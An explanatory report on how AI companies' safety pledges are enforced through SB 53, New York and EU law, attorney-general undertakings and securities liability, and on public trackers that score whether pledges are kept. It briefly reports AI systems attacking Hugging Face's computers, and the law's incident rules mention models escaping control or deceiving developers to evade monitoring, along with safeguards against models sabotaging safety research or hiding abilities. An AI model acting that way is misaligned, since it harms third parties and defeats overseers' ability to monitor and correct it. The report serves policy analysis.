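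The words "comply with" make a company's own policy legally binding, but SB 53 doesn't specify how strict that policy must be. If one company promised to stop training above a certain level of risk and another promised only to hold a meeting, the law would require each to do what it wrote. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

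The company can also change the framework without outside approval, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, though a company could still loosen a rule on March 1 and not tell the public until March 31.

The law gives less protection to promises outside the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed the policy's promise to pause, which apparently did not change the document that California law required it to follow. Dropping the 14-day wait that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026 probably wouldn't change that document either, unless Anthropic adds the wait to the compliance framework.

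SB 53's ban on false statements is broader, covering any materially false or misleading statement a company makes about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, wherever the statement appears. If Anthropic announced that it had kept to the 14-day wait and its logs showed otherwise, the attorney general could sue over the announcement even if the wait itself was voluntary. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

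#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A model escaping its developer's control or the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

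Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it under the law. The developer still has its other duties, however. If OpenAI's framework promised particular controls on internal testing and OpenAI didn't apply them, that could be a violation.

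Outsiders would struggle to prove such a violation without help from employees. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against "covered" employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to being fired, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. The retaliation rules are the only part of the law under which individuals can sue.

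"Covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. An engineer outside the safety team still has some protection, because an older state law covers any employee who reports a legal violation, and breaking a safety framework now counts as one. But that engineer may have less protection when warning about a danger that breaks no rule.

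#### The size of the penalty

According to the same analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. The law doesn't define how to count violations, and a long failure might count as many. Even so, a court judgment that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if it was trying to sell shares or win government contracts.

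### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI states in that framework that it will not release a high-risk model before putting safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026).

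The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

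A court would have to decide what the framework required on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. If the court agreed, OpenAI's clarification might look more like a change to the framework, and SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish and justify it as a change. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to consider whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

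SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements could protect what OpenAI said about its compliance. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI could owe a penalty even for an honest misreading. The court would set the amount based on how severe the violation was.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official action over the release is publicly known. The allegation is therefore unproven. The lack of known action also doesn't show that OpenAI complied, since only the attorney general can bring a case and he may have had other priorities.

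### New York and federal preemption

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely. Like SB 53, it covers large developers' safety frameworks and false statements, but it is stricter in some respects. A company will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

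Federal law could preempt, or override, all of these statutes. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

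Congress doesn't seem to have overridden state AI laws by November 2026. *Trust but Verify* still treated SB 53 as a law that California was putting into practice, and Governor Gavin Newsom complained that Washington had failed to create any meaningful oversight of AI. If Congress did override state AI laws, older consumer protection laws might survive, depending on the federal law's wording. California's case against OpenAI could then continue even if SB 53 could not be enforced.

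California may make its rules stricter. On November 18 the state published recommendations for state-set safety standards, independent testing, and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State standards would close the largest gap in SB 53, which lets each company choose its own. These are proposals, most of which the legislature would have to pass into law.

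### The European code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the duties come from the law, and the voluntary pledge is a way to meet them. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

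The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a company can fulfill these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but has to show by other means that it meets them.

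If a company that signed the code skips an outside evaluation the code calls for, the European Commission can't fine it just for breaking the code. The Commission would have to show that the company breached the Act, for example by failing to assess a serious risk properly. But the company would have lost its easiest defense, and the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing the code therefore makes a pledge more binding than the Seoul commitments, but less binding than a contract.

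The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be about $390 million for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The most California can seek for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, and the four months since August are too short for a contested case to finish.

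Under the Act, the Commission can also make a new promise binding. If it finds signs of a serious systemic risk, the company can offer specific safeguards, and the Commission can adopt a decision that requires the company to keep them. An observer should check whether such a decision exists before treating a promise to the Commission as voluntary.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities' assets and could have sued to block the change. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a list of commitments. Unlike most safety pledges, these commitments were made to named parties who gave something in return.

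On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders would earn. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The rule about the chair is easy to check because the members of both boards are public. The rule about directors' motives is much harder to enforce. If the board approved a risky release the week before a rival's launch, an attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that the directors were thinking about money. California's November complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, but its caption cites consumer and nuisance law, not these undertakings.

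Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its early donors, went to court to enforce its founding commitment to develop AI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, which he argued it had abandoned. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in 2026 that his claims had been "tossed", so no court had enforced the founding promises for him, even though he had given money and could say that he had relied on them. For anyone else's claim, the grounds of the ruling matter more than the result. A ruling that a donor sued too late would have little bearing on another donor who sued promptly, but a ruling that the founders had made no enforceable promise would weaken almost any similar case. An attorney general is also in a stronger position than a donor, because supervising charities is part of the job.

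### Safety statements in a prospectus

When a company sells shares, its statements about safety can also become statements to investors, with the same strict liability for errors as a prospectus. Liability depends on what the company asserts. "We follow our safety policy" is a claim about the present, so investors could sue if it was materially false when they bought their shares. A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over "We aim to develop AI responsibly" because the statement is so vague.

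Anthropic's registration statement includes a risk factor on its Responsible Scaling Policy. A risk factor warns investors about what could go wrong, and doesn't oblige the company to keep the policy. If a company has warned that it may revise its safety rules and then does so, investors will find it hard to argue that it misled them. The warning would protect it much less if it had already broken the rules but described this as only a possibility. The risk factor is therefore more useful when read with the description of the business, where a company is more likely to state what it actually does.

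Investors have recovered large sums over safety claims in other industries. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million without a trial. The shareholders' claim was for the fall in the share price, so investors in an AI company that broke a safety pledge would have little to recover if its shares didn't fall, however dangerous the breach.

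### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

A common objection to all these laws is that they punish companies for making promises. Under SB 53, a company that writes "we will pause training" risks a penalty if it doesn't pause, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" risks almost nothing. Lawyers would advise the second wording, and the public could end up with documents that are easier to enforce but promise less.

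Anthropic's two documents are some evidence for this. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework, which limited its exposure to penalties for breaking the more ambitious policy but also let it keep publishing goals it might otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how vague wording can help a company after an accusation, but not that OpenAI wrote the passage vaguely for that reason.

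The timing of the best-known retreats fits the objection less well. OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Soon after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but that promise was in its voluntary policy and the company gave other reasons. Companies weaken pledges for reasons other than liability, and two cases are too few to separate the causes.

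In August 2026, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, so it had an obvious interest in looking cooperative. Still, a company that expects to follow strict rules anyway may prefer a law that binds its competitors too.

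Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail. SB 53 already requires companies to address the ten subjects, but lets them be vague about each one. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. If the state required each framework to name its tests and the results that would trigger a safeguard, a company could no longer escape liability by leaving them out. It could still choose easy tests, so the state's November recommendations would also take that choice away from companies.

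## Tracking whether companies keep their public commitments

AI safety laws cover only some pledges, and most court cases start after something has gone wrong. To find out sooner whether a company is keeping its pledges, outsiders use trackers, public records that compare each pledge with evidence of what the company did. Many trackers also grade companies, and the grades depend a good deal on how the scorers treat missing evidence.

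### How a tracker works

Tracking a pledge starts with splitting it into promises small enough to check. In one sentence of the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned that sentence into four yes-or-no questions, so a company could get credit for advancing privacy even if it failed to protect children.

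The scorers then decide what counts as evidence. For the question about trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues wanted a company document that named such a team and showed it had enough resources or the authority to act. It is best to fix these rules before looking at any company. Wang and colleagues worked out some of theirs during scoring, as disagreements came up. That made the rules more precise but let the companies' documents influence them.

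Companies edit and delete web pages, so a tracker needs dated copies. Open Terms Archive, which records the policies of online services, has saved 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 11, 2025. Its older volunteer collection covered 48 services but ended in December 2025. For safety frameworks, *Published company policies*, from the AI testing nonprofit METR, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A scorer should judge each action by the version in force at the time, because someone who read only the latest version would not know that Anthropic had once promised to pause.

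Two people should score each promise separately and note the passage that supports each score. They should also invite the company to reply before they publish. For example, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon on December 18, 2024, for a statement on its progress under two sets of AI commitments. It gave Amazon about four weeks to respond and planned to publish its report in February.

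When the facts or the text change, the scorers update the entry but keep the old score on record. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, included only a draft from xAI, although xAI's deadline under the Seoul commitments had passed in February. xAI later published a full framework. The scorers should now mark that promise "kept late", because "kept" would hide the missed deadline.

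### A sample entry

The table below shows one entry, for the French AI developer Mistral's promise to publish a safety framework. The evidence comes from three trackers. The Midas Project (2025) graded the Seoul signatories just after the deadline, METR lists the frameworks that companies have published, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, including Mistral. Mistral's only reply appears in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

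| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks |
| Who promised, and to whom | Mistral, to the British and South Korean governments and the public |
| Source text | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 21, 2024; AGORA holds a copy from September 22, 2024 |
| Deadline | AI summit in France, February 10, 2025 |
| What counts as keeping it | A public document that says which severe risks Mistral tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
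| Evidence | February 2025: The Midas Project names Mistral among companies that fell short. December 2025: METR lists no framework. June 2026: the Future of Life Institute finds none |
| Status | Deadline missed; still not kept on June 3, 2026 |
| Confidence | High, because a published framework would be easy to find |
| Company's reply | None on the missing framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models |
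| Changes to the text | The UK government added signatories on February 7, 2025 |
| Next check | Mistral's next major model release |

Mistral may have an internal framework, but it promised to publish one. For promises that leave less public evidence, the status field also needs the options "cannot tell", "not yet due" and "withdrawn". Without them, scorers have to record every uncertain case as either a success or a failure.

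### The White House study

Wang and colleagues presented the most detailed check of a single set of pledges at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2025. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what it promised.

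| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

These scores average 52.5%. The paper reports 54% in one place and 53.3% in another, and its first version (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 52%. The differences are too small to matter, but they are a reason to quote the individual scores instead of an average.

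The results varied more by topic:

- Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made audio and images: 92.2%.
- Sharing information with governments and other companies: about 53%.
- Rewarding outsiders who report flaws: 34.4%.
- Protecting model weights from theft: 17%, with 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.)

On the other four topics, results on individual questions varied just as widely. Every company reported what its model could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

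The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they could not break the promise and received full marks. Each of them got four of the 30 possible points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members may have done more to keep their commitments, but the commitments were also more relevant to their work. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly builds models to protect model weights better.

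### The Seoul tracker and METR's list

In February 2025, the Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker found that 10 of the 16 original signatories had not publicly met every part of their promise to publish safety frameworks. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR checks only whether a company has published a framework, so its results can differ from the Midas Project's. Meta had a framework on METR's list by March 2025, but the Midas Project still counted Meta among the ten because it also judged what the frameworks contained. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

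Four more companies later joined the original 16. As of December 2025, METR listed six signatories that had still published nothing suitable, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. It listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. It shows what each company promised but does not measure whether the company kept its promises.

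### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it used public documents and a 35-question survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts graded the companies, although not every expert graded every category. Each expert could weight the indicators within a category freely. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each category, then averaged the category grades.

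| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Published; mostly carried out, by its own account |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Published; partly carried out |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Published; partly carried out |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Published; mostly carried out |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Signed, but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
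| xAI | F | 0.65 | Published; partly carried out |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed, but not published |

Most of the index covers things other than promise-keeping, such as how models perform on safety tests, so the overall grades do not rank companies by how well they keep their promises. Z.ai ranks above xAI, although xAI published its framework and Z.ai did not. The Seoul pledge is one of ten indicators in one category, and it would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade if a reviewer weighted all ten equally.

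Small differences in the grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute calls the grade a C+ in one place in its text.

In their written comments, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

### The transparency index, and which trackers are current

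Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had made several indicators harder, so the lower average does not prove that companies became more secretive, but some companies did disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

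This index tracks follow-through only for promises to publish information. A company can disclose very little and break no promise.

The AI Safety Index and METR's list of policies were both current in the second half of 2026. The transparency index is annual, and its latest edition is from December 2025. The White House study was done once, with evidence up to the end of 2024, and the Midas Project's grades reflect the situation in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute also lists when related projects were last updated. SaferAI, which rates safety frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not changed since September 2025.

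### How scoring choices can reverse a ranking

Suppose two companies each made ten promises, two about testing and eight about reporting. Company A publishes a lot, while Company B publishes little.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing promises | 0 kept, 2 broken | 2 kept |
| Reporting promises | 6 kept, 2 broken | 3 kept, 1 broken, 4 with no evidence |
| Score if silence counts as failure | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
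| Score if the scorers leave out silence | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |
| Score if silence counts as failure and each topic has equal weight | (0% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 37.5% | (100% + 37.5%) ÷ 2 = 68.75% |

Company A leads under the first method and trails under the other two. A tracker could avoid choosing a method by publishing a range. Company A kept 60% of its promises. Company B kept between 50% and 90%, depending on the four promises whose outcomes are unknown, so nobody can yet say which company did better.

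Wang and colleagues used the first method. Each of their 30 questions counted equally. Seven were about public reporting and two were about rewards for reporting flaws, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much toward a company's score.

### Objections and the trackers' replies

Public documents record a company's claims about itself, which may not match its conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's good mark on the Seoul pledge, for example, is based on Anthropic's own survey answer. Wang and colleagues sometimes rejected such claims. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws, but they gave it no point because it had not said that the program covered its AI systems. They were more lenient with Meta, giving it the point for protecting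 children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Scoring silence as failure can also seem unfair. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories had never promised to publish evidence, and a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept both points but answer that the companies made their promises very publicly, and that most could disclose more without harming their business or security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, so some disclosure is clearly possible. The answer is reasonable if readers take a zero to mean that a company has not shown it kept a promise, but people who read a headline about the scores will probably think the company did not keep it.

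Scorers also disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues' two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so this is weaker agreement than it sounds. The scorers disagreed on about seven of the 30 questions per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little. But Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification, so anyone can rescore the companies. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

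Some groups that score companies have a stake in the result. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes its evidence, which readers can use without relying on the grades.

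Evaluators can also have reasons to favor the companies they assess. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The transparency team had finished its scores by then, and another member reviewed his contributions.

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects only broken promises and inconsistent statements, so readers may find cases in it but can't calculate from it how often companies keep their word. The *OpenAI Report Card* is also critical of OpenAI, but it records a promise the company kept. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit would appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card graded this as meeting the minimum requirements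 "but not the intent", since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. A tracker should mark the promise as kept and put the criticism in a separate field.

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. The institute conceded a similar problem with Chinese companies in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), since China relies less on corporate self-governance and more on law. Its 2026 reviewers received a summary of Chinese rules.

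Finally, companies can tailor what they write to an index's scoring criteria. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. For a transparency index, this is mostly a success, because the index measures disclosure. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports has since fallen from 74% to 30% in 2025. Writing to the criteria is a bigger problem for a safety index. The 2026 reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company.

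Some readers would drop the numbers altogether. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which introduced a new version of AI Lab Watch, one reader called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman was not fond of the numbers either, but thought them "much better than nothing". The scores help readers find where companies differ most, but the individual entries are better evidence than the total.

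### What auditors, regulators and insiders add

Outside auditors can look at test records, internal schedules and computer logs that trackers cannot see, but so far they have done little of this. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Outsiders do test some models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay them. Payment alone does not discredit the results, since companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. It matters more whether the testers may publish their findings, and companies have disclosed little about that.

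Timing matters too. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. A tracker that recorded "tested before release" would be correct but would leave out the weeks when employees were already using the model.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Such a body would have much better access than today's trackers, but the companies it tested might fund it and help write its rules.

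Regulators can demand a company's records but may keep them confidential for years. Until a regulator publishes a finding, a tracker should record only that the regulator is investigating.

People inside OpenAI told reporters that its superalignment team had not received the computing power the company had promised, which no public document would have shown. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so they could not count this against OpenAI, which received the point for advancing safety research. Their rule treats companies equally because each controls what it publishes, but it also protects a company that behaves worse than its documents suggest.

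Press reports can also push a company to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 report notes that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed its strict rules against criticizing the company. By mid-2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published such a policy. Insiders see only part of a company and may have grievances, so a tracker should look for a second source or a document before changing a score.

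A newer kind of tracker tests the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Such tests can check a promise about what a model will refuse to do, but not a promise to delay training or share information with a government.

### Trackers for commercial deals

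None of the major safety trackers covers chip orders, investments or data centers, so an observer has to combine sources such as AIStockWire's ledger of signed computing contracts, Epoch AI's measurements of building sites and the companies' filings.

The same fields would work for commercial deals, with two more for conditions and termination rights. Nvidia and OpenAI's September 2025 release would need at least two entries. The entry for Nvidia's investment would now be marked "replaced", while the one for the first gigawatt of Nvidia systems would be marked "not yet due" until the end of December 2026. The tracker's makers would also have to merge duplicates, since ten news stories about one contract can look like several promises.
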